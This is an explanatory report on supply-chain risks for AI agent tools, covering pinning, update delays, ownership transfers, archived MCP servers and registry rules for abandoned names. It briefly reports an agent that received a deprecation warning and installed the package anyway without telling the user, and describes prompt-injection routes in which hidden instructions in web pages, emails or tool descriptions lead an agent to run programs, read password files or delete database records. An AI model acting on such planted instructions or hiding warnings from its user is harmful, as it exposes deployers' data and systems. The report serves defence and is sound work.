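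Lagermann then checked 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them fetched dependencies again at every launch, or at every installation or image build. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, but an attack has happened this way. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how uvx downloaded a malicious dependency when Cursor started a server. The victim noticed because their computer began to stutter. JavaScript tooling has the same weakness. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found that packages attackers had hijacked on npm were indirect dependencies of the official MCP software development kit for TypeScript.

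Pinning works when it covers everything. Corelight installed five servers once from complete lock files, launched them directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks it started them 457 times, and the installed packages never changed.

But frozen code goes out of date. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on when to update. An orphaned server has no maintainer to give that advice, so the deployer has to watch for flaws in dozens of packages or accept the risk.

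Pinning a tool's version also does not fix what the tool fetches while it runs. An agent with a frozen copy of the malicious Paperclip guide would still have downloaded whatever the attacker's server offered that day. A deployer cannot pin a remote MCP server, because its code runs on the provider's machines.

### What a seven-day wait would have changed

A host or package manager can refuse to install any version until it has been public for some days, in the hope that somebody will find any malware first. The dates of the postmark-mcp case can be used to work out what a seven-day wait would have achieved.

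The earliest clean version would have become installable on 22 September, and version 1.0.16, the bad release, on 24 September, a day before Koi's report. The bad release would have been available for one day instead of eight. If the 1,643 downloads were spread evenly over the ten days from upload to report, about 1,310 came after the bad release, including about 160 on the last day. The wait would have prevented roughly 1,150 of those, or seven in eight. The number of people protected would be smaller, since many downloads were probably automatic.

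That estimate assumes people install once. Someone who installed a clean version on 22 September and allowed updates would have received the bad one on 24 September and leaked a day's email instead of up to a week's. A ten-day wait would have prevented the leak.

| Case | Bad version appeared | Removed or publicly reported | Time exposed | With a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven extension | 25 December 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 25 hours | None |
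| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 8 days | 1 day |
| Paperclip skills | 11 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 22 days | 15 days |
| The Great Suspender | October 2020 | 4 February 2021 | About 4 months | About a week less |

Waiting before installing an update is most useful against a stolen account whose owner notices quickly. It would have done little about The Great Suspender, because Google took months to act on a problem that a few people knew about. Chrome users could not easily have delayed the update anyway. McConnell says the only way to stop Chrome from updating the extension was to install a copy from source.

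The result also depends on when the waiting period starts. A host that counted seven days from the Paperclip skills' first appearance on Skills.sh would have accepted them on 12 July, the day after they turned malicious. The count has to restart whenever any file in the skill changes.

Waiting also delays repairs. A user who receives a bad version on the seventh day, just before its developer publishes a fix, keeps the bad version for another week unless the host makes an exception. Hosts need a fast route for security fixes, but attackers will try to use it by describing their own releases as urgent. If everyone waits, there may also be no early victims to report an attack. That is less of a problem where scanners examine new releases, as they did on PyPI. But the victim at FutureSearch found the litellm attack by running the compromised release, and a universal wait might only have postponed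 that discovery.

### Comparing a tool with its earlier self

A catalogue operator can also look for changes. Glama, for example, connects to remote servers on a schedule, records the name, description and inputs of every tool, and compares them with the previous scan. It keeps the history and searches new wording for instructions aimed at the model, such as a request to send data elsewhere. Glama shows suspicious changes on the server's public page, so a deployer has to look there or the host has to fetch the warning.

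This would catch a weather tool whose description was changed to include an instruction to read the user's password file first, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp, where one added line changed how the program handled an email without requiring a change to the tool's description. A dishonest operator can also recognise Glama's test account and show it only harmless behaviour, much as the server behind The Great Suspender's script sent a harmless copy to anyone who visited directly.

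Comparing all of the code is better when the code is available. One new line with an unfamiliar email address is easy to spot in a comparison of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16, and Koi's software flagged 1.0.16. For skills, the comparison has to cover every file in the folder, including those the agent seldom opens.

### Asking again when the owner changes

Neither of the two browser stores asks users to agree to a new owner. Google's staff transfer the extension, and Microsoft asks only the buyer and seller for consent. A host for agent tools could do better. If invoice-mcp changed hands, the host could keep running the installed version, hold back updates, and ask the deployer whether to accept the new publisher. If the tool ran on a remote server, the host would also have to suspend calls, since the new owner would control the running program from the first day.

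Checking whether a tool has changed owner would have warned The Great Suspender's users four months before the harmful release. It would not have helped Cyberhaven's customers, because the thief used the owner's account. It would also have missed postmark-mcp and the Paperclip clones, because the people behind them never changed. A new owner can also avoid the check by buying the company that holds the account or by having the seller add them as a member.

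People tend to accept prompts that interrupt their work, and an agent with broad authority might accept one on its deployer's behalf. The catalogue operator is better placed to act because it processes the transfer and can hold the new owner's first releases for a full review before any user receives them. It has even more reason to do this when a registry hands over an abandoned package, because the old owner is not there to vouch for the new one. The review can be simple. The October release of The Great Suspender did not match its public repository, and a reviewer who compared the two would have seen the difference before two million browsers received the release.

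## Tools that nobody maintains any more

The danger with an orphaned tool is that nobody will fix the next flaw found in its old code, whereas the danger with a tool that changes hands comes from new code.

The best-documented orphaned agent tools are the old reference servers, which Anthropic published to show developers how MCP works. In May 2025 the protocol's maintainers moved most of them into an archive. Under the archive's notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, the servers will get no further security updates or bug fixes, and people use them at their own risk.

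### How agents keep installing them

In November 2026 Glow Labs, the research arm of the security company Glow, published a study of how deprecated servers still reach developers' machines. Its researchers read transcripts of real sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested one. In one case that Zorz describes, the agent picked Anthropic's archived server even though GitHub's own maintained server was available.

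In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow calls the pattern MCPhantom and found it in hosts including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow looked only at sessions where a deprecated server turned up, so its 98% figure does not measure how often agents install archived servers. The figure does suggest that warning users would achieve little, since they seldom choose the package.

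Download counts give a rough idea of how much these tools are still used. Glow counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, or about a million a month. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports 21,000 downloads a week for the PostgreSQL server alone in August 2025. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* reports that the server's monthly downloads rose from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 five months later, and attributes them to a mixture of demonstrations, automated tests, new projects and teams working with real data. The server therefore has far fewer users than downloads, but its use has clearly grown since its maintainers gave it up.

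### Flaws without a fix

Glow found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a browser. An attacker can plant instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page, and get it to start any program on the machine instead of the browser. npm's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer* suggests how this could work. The tool that opens web pages also accepts launch options, and one example on the npm page uses such an option to set which program starts. The host allows the call because the developer approved web browsing.

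The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server and no longer maintained it. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use the flaw. The maintainers offered to look at marking the npm package as deprecated. Its npm page carries a deprecation notice, but it is unclear whether they added it before or after the report. The notice refers readers to npm's support desk and names no replacement.

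Other researchers had already found flaws in the same archive. Datadog found one in the PostgreSQL server, which is supposed to let agents read a database without changing it. The server runs each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses changes, but it does not check whether the query contains more than one command. If the first command closes the transaction, the rest run with all the rights of the server's database account. Pauly, who reviewed the server's code and sells a competing product, nevertheless wrote that the read-only mode stops an agent from deleting a table. A deployer who skimmed the code could easily make the same mistake.

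Trend Micro found a similar flaw in the archived SQLite server. The maintainers don't plan to patch it. Other developers had already forked the code, so their copies may have the flaw too.

### A retirement without a forwarding address

Maintainers are entitled to stop work on free software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers announced their decision openly but did much less to help users find replacements. The main README of the MCP servers project lists 13 archived servers and gives a successor for only two, Brave Search and Slack. The archive's notice directs production users to the active repository, but none of the seven servers there is for PostgreSQL.

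The README also contains a sample configuration that still installs the archived GitHub and PostgreSQL packages, so an agent that relied on the project's current documentation instead of its training data could end up with the same packages.

In May 2026, a developer who had scanned 200 MCP packages asked the maintainers to add deprecation notices pointing to replacements (wei, 2026). Six of the official packages had gone more than a year without a release, and none of the six linked to its source code. A program that finds one of them on npm therefore cannot follow a link to the archived repository and its warning.

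The games company Unity handled a similar retirement better. It deprecated the MCP server in its AI Assistant package but supplied a free official replacement that agents connect to in the same way, according to IndieBots' *Unity's MCP server is deprecated* (2026). Unity had a commercial reason to keep those users, unlike the MCP maintainers, who had written their servers as teaching examples.

### Four parties who could fix it

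Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, told Zorz that a fix could come from host makers, model makers, the packages' owners or security companies.

The host runs the installation command, so its maker could have it check npm's deprecation flag first and refuse the package or warn the user. This would take a fraction of a second and very little code. The check has to be in the host's program because the model may not act on what it finds. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the deprecation message, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Cohen objects that the check works only if every host maker adopts it. That seems too strong, since a host maker that added the check would protect its own users even if its rivals did not. Host makers have only a modest incentive to add it, because users notice when an agent refuses a request but not when the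 refusal prevents an attack.

Cohen thinks model makers are unlikely to update their models for this, because of the cost. But they regularly release new models with later training data, so the knowledge will be refreshed anyway. The harder problem is that the old names appear in years of tutorials and in the project's own README, and new models will learn them from there. Correcting the README would take almost no effort.

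Cohen argues that only a patch from the package owners would protect people who keep using these servers. The owners have the most power, since a repaired release would reach new installations at once, and nobody else can publish one under the old name unless npm reassigns it. The work is small, at least for the PostgreSQL server, which has about 130 lines of code. But the owners have little incentive, because one patch would invite requests for more. They could instead publish a final release that fixes the known vulnerabilities and names a successor. A release that deliberately failed to start would be safer still, but it would break thousands of working installations, some of which have no obvious replacement.

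Security companies can block a bad command just before it runs, but only for customers who pay. Their incentive is strong but not entirely healthy, because they earn money while the flaws stay open. Glow, which sells software that blocks risky programs on work devices, emerged in July 2026 with $180 million in funding, according to *Ex-Meta founder’s Glow raises $180M for AI endpoint security* (Dina, 2026). Its commercial interest is a reason to discount the name MCPhantom more than the findings, since the archive notice and the npm packages are public.

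Anthropic is involved in the first three groups. It could add the check to Claude Code on its own. A final release of the packages would be the most helpful step for users of other hosts.

### How catalogues treat neglected software

npm still installs a package after its publisher has deprecated it, and shows only a warning. tianpan.co's *The MCP Server Graveyard* (2026) cites research that found publishers had deprecated 8.2% of the most-downloaded npm packages, and puts weekly downloads of deprecated packages at more than two billion.

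Archiving a GitHub repository has even less effect on users, because it doesn't change the package on npm. Since January 2025, PyPI has let owners archive a project, which blocks new releases and adds a notice to the project's page.

In Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, volunteers package each program, and every package is supposed to have a named person or team responsible for it. A Debian maintainer who gives up a package puts it on a public list of orphaned packages, where another volunteer can adopt it, and a quality assurance group makes essential repairs in the meantime. Fedora retires a package that stays orphaned for six weeks, and warns the maintainers of other packages that depend on it. This works because the distributions' volunteers build every package themselves and know who is responsible for it, whereas the operator of a scraped index has no list of who maintains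 each tool.

The operators of CRAN, the main catalogue for the statistical language R, repeatedly test every package against current versions of R. If a package fails, they email the maintainer a deadline for fixing it, and they archive the package if no fix arrives. The ordinary installation command then no longer finds it, but the source code stays available. Other packages that need it must stop using it or be archived too, which gives their maintainers a reason to step in.

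App stores use age to identify neglected apps. Apple said in 2022 that if an app has had no update in three years and hardly any downloads in the past twelve months, its developer gets 90 days to update it before Apple removes it from the store. People who already have the app can keep it. Makers of small, finished games protested that their work did not need updates. Google Play instead requires apps to target a fairly recent version of Android, and hides those that don't from new users with newer phones.

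| Catalogue | What triggers action | Consequence | Applied to the archived PostgreSQL server |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | The publisher sets a flag | A warning on installation | Downloads went on rising after the flag |
| Debian, Fedora | Nobody is responsible for the package | Adoption, or eventual removal | Adoption or removal |
| CRAN | Failed tests and a missed deadline | Archiving | Nothing, unless a test covers the flaw |
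| Apple's App Store | Three years without updates and very few downloads | Removal after 90 days | Nothing, because the server is too popular |
| Google Play | The app targets an old Android version | Hidden from new users with newer phones | Hidden, if the catalogue required a recent protocol version |

Apple's rule removes apps that few people download, which keeps a store uncluttered. Applied to agent tools, it would exempt the most dangerous orphans, since a popular one gives an attacker more victims. The operator of an agent tool catalogue could more easily automate a rule modelled on Google's, by testing which version of MCP a server supports. But that rule would also hide small, finished tools that still work well.

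The distributions' approach suits agent tools best. An operator could write to each verified publisher once a year and ask them to confirm that they still maintain the tool. If the publisher did not answer after a reminder, the operator would label the tool as orphaned and remove it from search results. The operator would label unclaimed listings "maintainer unknown" from the start. Developers would only have to click once a year, and a tool that needs no more updates would stay in search results as long as its publisher replied.

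Existing labels on agent tools are inconsistent. Glama's *MCP Verify* displays a letter grade for each server's maintenance, which is useful. Cult of Claude's *Puppeteer MCP Server*, a page in a small independent directory, marks the archived server as both "Editor's Pick" and "Archived (no security updates)". DepScope's *puppeteer-mcp-server*, part of a service that rates packages for AI agents, rates a different browser server, last updated in March 2025. The page gives that server 5 out of 25 for maintenance but still recommends it as "safe to use". The server gets full marks for security because nobody has reported a vulnerability, but for an orphan with few users, that may only mean that nobody has looked. Glow's four flaws had no entries in the public vulnerability database either.

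### What a deployer can do

The first step is to find every copy. Ordinary security software tends to miss these servers, as Zorz explains. Monitoring programs record a trusted application installing a public package, which looks routine. Scanners that read a project's list of dependencies find nothing, because the host starts the server directly through npx, a program that downloads and runs npm packages. Glow concludes that the server can be detected only on the user's own machine. But a company that routes its npm downloads through its own proxy can also see every package name and block the ones it does not want. Searching the hosts' configuration files finds most of the rest.

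For each orphan, the deployer can replace it, adopt a fork, isolate it or switch it off.

Replacing an abandoned tool with a server from the company that runs the underlying service is usually best. In a ranking of 65 MCP servers, all 37 vendor-run servers were maintained, and the only abandoned ones were old reference servers and community projects. The list was selective, so the share of all vendor-run servers that are maintained is probably lower.

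Servers maintained by a vendor also have flaws, but the vendor repairs them. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that attackers could get past the read-only protection in the company's own PostgreSQL server and run commands on some database machines. AWS published this bulletin on 9 September, but the repaired version, 1.1.7, had been out since 25 June, according to *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), which covers another flaw in the same server. Deployers who updated routinely therefore got the fix up to eleven weeks before those who waited for the announcement.

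Other replacements need more care. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways to bypass the read-only protection of 14 database servers in July 2026. Forkast describes a flaw in Postgres MCP Pro, a popular community server, that had not yet been patched. Socket's page for *postgres-mcp-hardened* advertises a drop-in replacement for the archived server and lists a single maintainer, so the package could also be orphaned. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared 9,695 MCP servers and found that popularity, activity and verification badges did not reliably indicate security.

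*Adopting a fork* means copying the code, repairing it and becoming its maintainer. The deployer keeps a tool that already fits its work, but has to find and fix every later flaw. It may also take on legal duties if it ships the fork inside a product. It should copy the code early, because the repository may disappear. Glama, which has been backing up MCP repositories, reported that 3% had disappeared in under a year.

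*Isolating* the tool means leaving its flaws in place and limiting the damage they can do. The Puppeteer server, for example, could run in a container, a sealed environment with none of the user's files or passwords in it. Pinning the server to its old version is not a substitute, because Corelight's tests, reported by Zorz, showed that a pinned server can still load new dependencies.

*Switching off* an unmaintained tool removes both its risk and its benefit. This is the right choice for tools that nobody remembers requesting, which may be a large share of the unmaintained tools found in a first inventory.

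### An example: a wholesaler's order database

Suppose a wholesaler has 12 sales analysts who ask an agent questions about orders. Each analyst's laptop runs the archived PostgreSQL server, which logs in with the database administrator's account because someone already had that password. The agent also reads customers' emails. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that lead the agent to submit a query closing the read-only transaction and deleting the orders.

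The wholesaler should isolate the server the day it finds this out. An engineer creates a database account that can only read the five tables the analysts need, changes the administrator's password and sets up the laptops to use the new account. AWS (2026) recommends the same measure for its own server because the database then enforces the limit on every query. The attacker's query would still escape the transaction, but PostgreSQL would not let it delete anything.

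A manipulated agent could still leak whatever the new account can read, so the five tables should not include bank details. A very long query could also slow the database down for everyone. A time limit on the account helps only against accidents, because a PostgreSQL session can change its own time limit and a hostile query could do so first. Pointing the server at a copy of the database prevents the slowdown but requires a second machine.

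The wholesaler then has time to choose a long-term arrangement. The figures below are rough assumptions in working days.

| Choice | Work now | Work each year | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a vendor's server | 4 days | 5 days of updates and tests | New flaws, which the vendor repairs |
| Adopt a fork | 4 days | 15 days of updates and repairs | New flaws, which the wholesaler must repair |
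| Isolate only | 1 day and a second machine | 2 days | The old flaws, with limited damage |
| Switch off | Half a day | 110 days of analysts' time | No risk from this server |

The last row is based on the assumption that the agent saves each analyst 20 minutes a day. For 12 analysts, that is 4 hours a day, or 880 hours over 220 working days. If only one analyst used the agent, twice a week, switching it off would take up less than four days of that analyst's time a year, which is less than maintaining a replacement would take.

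If the wholesaler's database provider offers its own server, switching to it is the best choice here. The analysts will have to retest their usual questions, because the new server's tools will have different names and descriptions. Otherwise, a fork is realistic, because the program has only 130 lines and an engineer can read it in an afternoon. Datadog found that an existing fork by the makers of the Zed code editor had already fixed the flaw. For a server with thousands of lines and dozens of dependencies, 15 days a year would be far too low an estimate, and isolation would look better.

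The wholesaler should also block the archived package's name at its npm proxy. Otherwise, when the next analyst asks an agent to connect to the database, the model may recall the old package's name and the agent may install it again.

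## What to do with abandoned names

The wholesaler can block the old package's name on its own network, but only npm's staff can decide who may publish under that name. Catalogue operators face this decision whenever a maintainer leaves for good, because people and agents keep using the name. An operator can transfer the name to a new maintainer, freeze it so nobody can publish under it again, or release it to whoever asks next.

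### The case for each choice

Transferring the name helps existing users most. The new maintainer can publish a fix under the old name, which reaches even users who don't know the old maintainer has left. Without a transfer, someone has to publish a fork under another name, and users have to hear about it. A participant in *Child Thread*, a discussion on the Rust programming language forum, argues that many projects using an important abandoned package would never notice which fork to move to. The danger of a transfer is impersonation, since users' trust in the old maintainer passes to someone they know nothing about. The absent owner also loses the name and its audience, though a free licence already lets anyone copy the code.

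Freezing a name stops strangers from exploiting it, and an owner who returns finds the work as they left it. Staff also don't have to judge anyone's honesty. But known flaws stay in the frozen code, and over time fewer good names are left for newcomers.

Releasing an abandoned name is easiest to defend when nobody uses it. Someone with a working project seems to have a better claim to a short name than a person who uploaded a test years ago and forgot it. During the debate over PyPI's policy, Rose (2017), in *RFC 2*, objected that installers would suddenly pick up a different project. Bussonnier (2017), in *RFC 2*, quotes a proposed remedy of locking the old versions and making the new owner start above a set version number. That would protect users who had pinned an exact version, but a host that fetches the newest version at every launch would still run the new owner's program.

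### Package registries

PyPI's rules come from *PEP 541*, which the Python Software Foundation's packaging group approved in March 2018. In it, van Rossum (2018) recalled that mypy, a tool for checking Python code, got its PyPI name from an inactive project whose owner didn't answer email.

Under PyPI's *Name Retention*, a project counts as abandoned only if staff cannot reach the owner, the owner has made no release in 12 months, and the owner shows no activity on the project's home page. Staff try at least three times, using the addresses in the owner's profile, the package and its documentation, and give up after six weeks. A volunteer who wants to continue the project must also show their own failed attempts to contact the owner, improvements made in a fork, and a reason why the fork cannot use another name.

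Someone who wants the name for a different project must meet stricter conditions. The new project must already exist and be notable, and download figures must show that nobody is using the old one. Staff never reassign a name if they can reach the owner and the owner objects. The policy has no provision for telling users about a new owner.

npm's staff used to be more obliging. Under an old npm policy, the claimant emailed the author, and staff would "sort it out" if nothing had come of it after a few weeks. Under npm's *Dispute Resolution*, they no longer consider requests based on inactivity. A company can still ask for a name that people might confuse with its own, but staff may refuse even a valid claim if handing over the name would endanger packages that depend on it. Scoped packages cannot move to another account at all, according to npm, because the scope is the account's name.

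Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018) explains why the staff of crates.io, Rust's package registry, preferred to assign names first come, first served. They expected that if they required regular updates, squatters would publish them and the rule might hurt stable packages. They also expected that judging each case would lead to bad mistakes and regular controversies. They still offered to contact absent owners for applicants, but decided to stop in 2024 because requests had multiplied and seldom succeeded. An applicant who gets no reply from an owner now has to choose another name, so an abandoned package is in effect frozen.

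RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, also assigns names on a first-come basis. Its staff "may" mediate if an owner is unreachable, but they set no deadline. *Rubygems Adoptions* (sonalkr132, 2022) describes an adoption scheme they tried in 2022. Owners could advertise for successors, and anyone could ask to take over a package that had gone a year without an update and had fewer than 10,000 total downloads. These requests went to the owner, so the scheme did not help when the owner had disappeared. RubyGems has since removed it.

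### WordPress and Debian

The volunteers who run the plugin directory for WordPress, the website software, have the most careful transfer procedure of the seven. Under WordPress' *Take Over an Existing Plugin*, the applicant first tries to reach the developer. The applicant then has to correct the code, including any flaws the old developer left, and submit all of it for the same review that a new plugin gets. The review team then writes to the developer, who has 30 days to reply. If the developer refuses, the applicant has to publish a fork instead. If the developer doesn't reply, the team will probably approve the transfer. It closes the plugin until the new owner has uploaded the update and the team has checked it again.

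The team is more reluctant to transfer plugins with 100,000 or more users, and it won't transfer a plugin just because someone wants the name. The new owner has to disclose the change of ownership in the plugin's readme file. The team also respects developers' requests to close their plugins when they die.

Debian allows anyone to adopt an officially orphaned package without permission. Debian's *Managing Packages* describes a procedure called salvaging for neglected packages that still have a maintainer. The volunteer announces the plan in a public bug report and copies the maintainer, who has 21 days to object. Any objection ends the process. Otherwise, the volunteer uploads a new version to a queue that holds it for at least seven more days, during which the maintainer can still cancel the upload. Debian lists signs of neglect, such as six months without visible activity, and tells volunteers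 to give the maintainer the benefit of the doubt.

Even in a project with written rules, it is hard to declare a maintainer absent. Salvaging is only for people who intend to maintain the package, but in a December 2025 mailing-list post, werdahias (2025) complained that some developers were using it just to declare packages orphaned, and suggested improving the procedure for missing maintainers instead. Earlier that year, a participant in *ITN procedure?* (2025) insisted that nobody should orphan a package without the consent of its maintainer or of the team that tracks missing ones.

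Finding successors may be even harder. Debian's *Work-Needing and Prospective Packages* lists 1,127 orphaned packages and 75 that volunteers are adopting. On a related list, Debian's *Packages in need of a new maintainer*, some requests have been open for 2,611 days, or more than seven years. According to a 2014 message in *Discontinuing a plugin on WordPress.org*, only about ten plugins had ever found an adopter. A catalogue that relies on transfers needs a rule for names that no honest person wants to take over.

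### GitHub's partial freeze

GitHub handles names automatically. According to GitHub, its staff review only trademark complaints. They will not release an account name because it looks unused, though they were once more willing to. In the comments on *How I got the Github username of my dreams* (Lucis, 2020), one reader reports obtaining a dormant name on request, and another quotes GitHub's later refusal. As described earlier, strangers can register the old names of deleted and renamed accounts. Closing an account properly therefore exposes everyone who still relies on its name, while an owner who does nothing keeps the name.

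To limit the damage, GitHub freezes some combinations of account and repository name. The main threshold, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*, is more than 100 clones, or downloaded copies, in the week before the deletion. GitHub's *Username reference* applies the same threshold to renamed accounts. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) justifies the threshold as a compromise, since freezing every old name would inconvenience users without improving security. SecurityWeek reports that researchers have repeatedly found ways around the freeze, though GitHub fixed the one described in the article.

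The threshold works poorly for agent tools because most users of a server published on npm never clone its repository. A server that hundreds of companies run may have had only a few clones in its last week.

| Catalogue | Who decides | Evidence and waiting time | What dependents are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Staff, with a committee for hard cases | Unreachable owner (six weeks), 12 months without a release, a working fork | No notice in the policy |
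| npm | Support staff | A confusing name or a trademark; inactivity does not count | No notice in the policy |
| crates.io | The current owner | The owner's consent | No notice in the policy |
| RubyGems | The current owner; staff may mediate | The owner's consent | No notice in the policy |
| WordPress | The plugin review team | Reviewed code, failed contact, 30 days without a reply | A line in the readme |
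| Debian | The volunteer, unless a maintainer objects | Signs of neglect, 21 days plus at least seven | A public bug report and a changelog entry |
| GitHub | An automatic rule | Deletion plus 90 days, or a change of name | Nothing |

### How event-stream changed hands

Most of these rules would have allowed the best-known bad handover, because the owner agreed to it. event-stream was a JavaScript package for processing data, with about two million downloads a week in 2018. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and earned nothing from it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed to offer help and made some useful changes, and Tarr gave the stranger the right to publish.

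On 9 September 2018 right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which added a small new dependency called flatmap-stream, whose code was harmless at that point. A week later right9ctrl released version 4.0.0 without it, so anyone who examined the newest version found nothing odd. But many projects stayed on version 3 and kept installing 3.3.6. When a malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared on 5 October, those projects installed it automatically.

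The attacker had encrypted the harmful code using one program's description as the key, so it ran only when developers at BitPay, a payments company, built their Copay bitcoin wallet. Inside the wallet, it stole the keys of users who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. A student, Ayrton Sparling, reported the code on 20 November after tracing an unrelated warning about outdated encryption functions. npm removed the malicious package on 26 November, 52 days after it appeared, and took control of event-stream itself.

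A reviewer who checked the new owner's first release would have seen a new dependency with clean code. The harmful code came four weeks later, in a package whose ownership had never changed. A catalogue operator who reviews transferred tools therefore has to examine any dependencies the new owner adds and keep monitoring them.

Competence tests do not stop a patient attacker either. The person calling themselves Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression program used in most Linux systems, for more than two years before hiding a backdoor in it in 2024. An applicant like that could easily meet PyPI's requirement to show improvements in a fork. And since Tarr was reachable and willing, PyPI's tests for abandonment would not have applied. PEP 541 barely covers voluntary transfers, according to *PEP 541 and friendly PyPI transfers*. WordPress, by contrast, expects new owners to review the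 whole plugin even when the developer hands it over willingly.

### Attackers who reuse deleted names

An attacker can avoid the approval process by waiting for an owner to delete a package and then registering its name. The owner of pingdomv3, a Python package for a website-monitoring service, deleted it on 30 March 2024. Someone else registered the name that day and published a harmless release. On 12 April the new owner added hidden code that fetched instructions from a remote server if it was running on Jenkins, a system companies use to build software. PyPI would have made a stranger wait at least six weeks to take over an abandoned name, but it let anyone register a deleted one immediately.

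The security firm JFrog, which found the attack, estimated that a stranger could take over about 22,000 deleted PyPI packages in the same way, counting only those with more than 100,000 downloads or over six months of activity. JFrog then registered the most popular names itself and uploaded empty packages, which had nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. Many of these downloads were probably automatic, but a malicious package would have reached the same machines.

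npm's staff learned this lesson earlier. In 2016, after the author of a tiny package called left-pad deleted it and broke thousands of projects, npm restricted deletions and promised to put a placeholder under any fully deleted name, as InfoQ (2016) reported. In January 2018 it made an exception by accident. Its spam filter removed a legitimate user's packages, and other people published under some of the names before staff could restore them. According to InfoQ (2018), none of the replacements was malicious.

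Today an owner can delete an older npm package only if no other npm package depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single maintainer. After a full deletion, nobody can reuse the old version numbers, and the owner must wait 24 hours before publishing under the name again. It is unclear from the npm policy whether somebody else may take the name after that. The dependency test does not count companies that use an MCP server, because hosts start these servers directly from a configuration file. A server that 50 companies use may therefore have no dependent packages and qualify for deletion.

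AI models have the same weakness as tools. In September 2025 Unit 42 showed that anyone could register the names of deleted accounts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and upload replacement models under the same names. Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered some of the originals. When Unit 42 deployed its replacements from those catalogues, it gained access to the machines that ran them. Google has since begun scanning for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist.

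*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in October 2026, in npm's Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved GitHub repository publish a package without a stored password. npm recognised the repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number, so someone who obtained the old name could inherit the right to publish. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million total downloads. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages, but this does not mean that anyone had attacked that package. The article is a contributed piece based on Bloom's own research.

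### Expired email domains

An attacker can also take over a package by buying the expired domain of its maintainer's email address. The owner of ctx, a small Python package, had last updated it in 2014. On 14 May 2022 somebody registered the owner's expired email domain and used it to receive a password reset link from PyPI. The attacker then published versions that collected environment variables, where programs often keep passwords for cloud services. PyPI removed those versions ten days later, after about 27,000 downloads, many of them by mirrors. The same attacker took over phpass, a PHP library, by registering the username of a deleted GitHub account that the library's catalogue entry still pointed to.

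In a 2022 study of 1.63 million npm packages, Nusrat Zahan and colleagues found 2,818 maintainer accounts with email addresses on expired domains. An attacker could have used these accounts to take over 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of those studied, which is similar to the proportion of exposed listings in the MCP indexes.

Since 2025, PyPI has automatically checked every 30 days whether the domains in its users' email addresses have expired. If one has, PyPI marks the address as unverified and stops sending password resets to it. By August 2025 it had done this to more than 1,800 addresses in about two months. Two-factor login, compulsory since 2024, also makes accounts harder to take over. npm also blocks password resets for accounts whose email domains have lapsed.

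The checks miss a domain that changed hands before they began, because it now looks like any other active domain. They also miss domains that owners sell without letting them lapse. The buyer of such a domain could also answer as the owner when PyPI's staff write to the owner's address about a PEP 541 request, and approve a transfer.

### What catalogues of agent tools do

The operators of agent-tool catalogues have written much less about abandoned names. The MCP Registry's maintainers have rules on removing harmful entries, described earlier, but appear to have no procedure for giving an abandoned name to a new maintainer. They can do without one because each name belongs to whoever controls the associated GitHub account or domain. In practice, who gets an abandoned name depends on GitHub's automatic rule and the domain market.

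GitHub's freeze gives the Registry little protection because it covers combinations of account and repository, while Registry names depend only on the account. Even if GitHub froze harbour-dev/invoice-mcp, a stranger who registered the deleted account's name might still be able to update the old Registry entry. The Registry's maintainers could prevent this by storing GitHub's permanent ID number for each account and refusing logins with a different number. Domains have no permanent ID, but the maintainers could hold updates to an entry if its domain was registered after the entry was published.

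Smithery and Glama do not appear to publish rules on abandoned names either. Glama lets anyone who controls the repository claim its entry, so the outcome there also depends on GitHub. ClawHub's staff review of ownership claims, described earlier, is the most complete procedure, but it is designed for people who say that a name is already theirs. A volunteer who wants to repair an abandoned skill has no trademark or project history to use as evidence, and ClawHub does not seem to have written down how long the volunteer must wait or how it decides that a skill is abandoned.

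### One request under three rules

Suppose harbour-dev published a package called invoice-mcp, last updated it 14 months ago and then disappeared. About 600 installations fetch the newest version whenever their hosts start. An engineer at an accounting firm finds that a specially written invoice can make the server run commands, and fixes the flaw in a fork. On 1 March the engineer asks to take over the package name.

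The engineer shows PyPI staff the unanswered emails, the repaired fork, and evidence that hundreds of configuration files contain the old name. Staff start writing to the owner that day and give up on 12 April. They can then transfer the name, although past requests have waited for months. The repair reaches all 600 installations the next time their hosts start, and nobody has to approve the new owner.

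npm staff refuse the request because it is based on inactivity. The engineer publishes the fork under a new name the same day, but the 600 installations keep running the flawed version unless their deployers hear about it.

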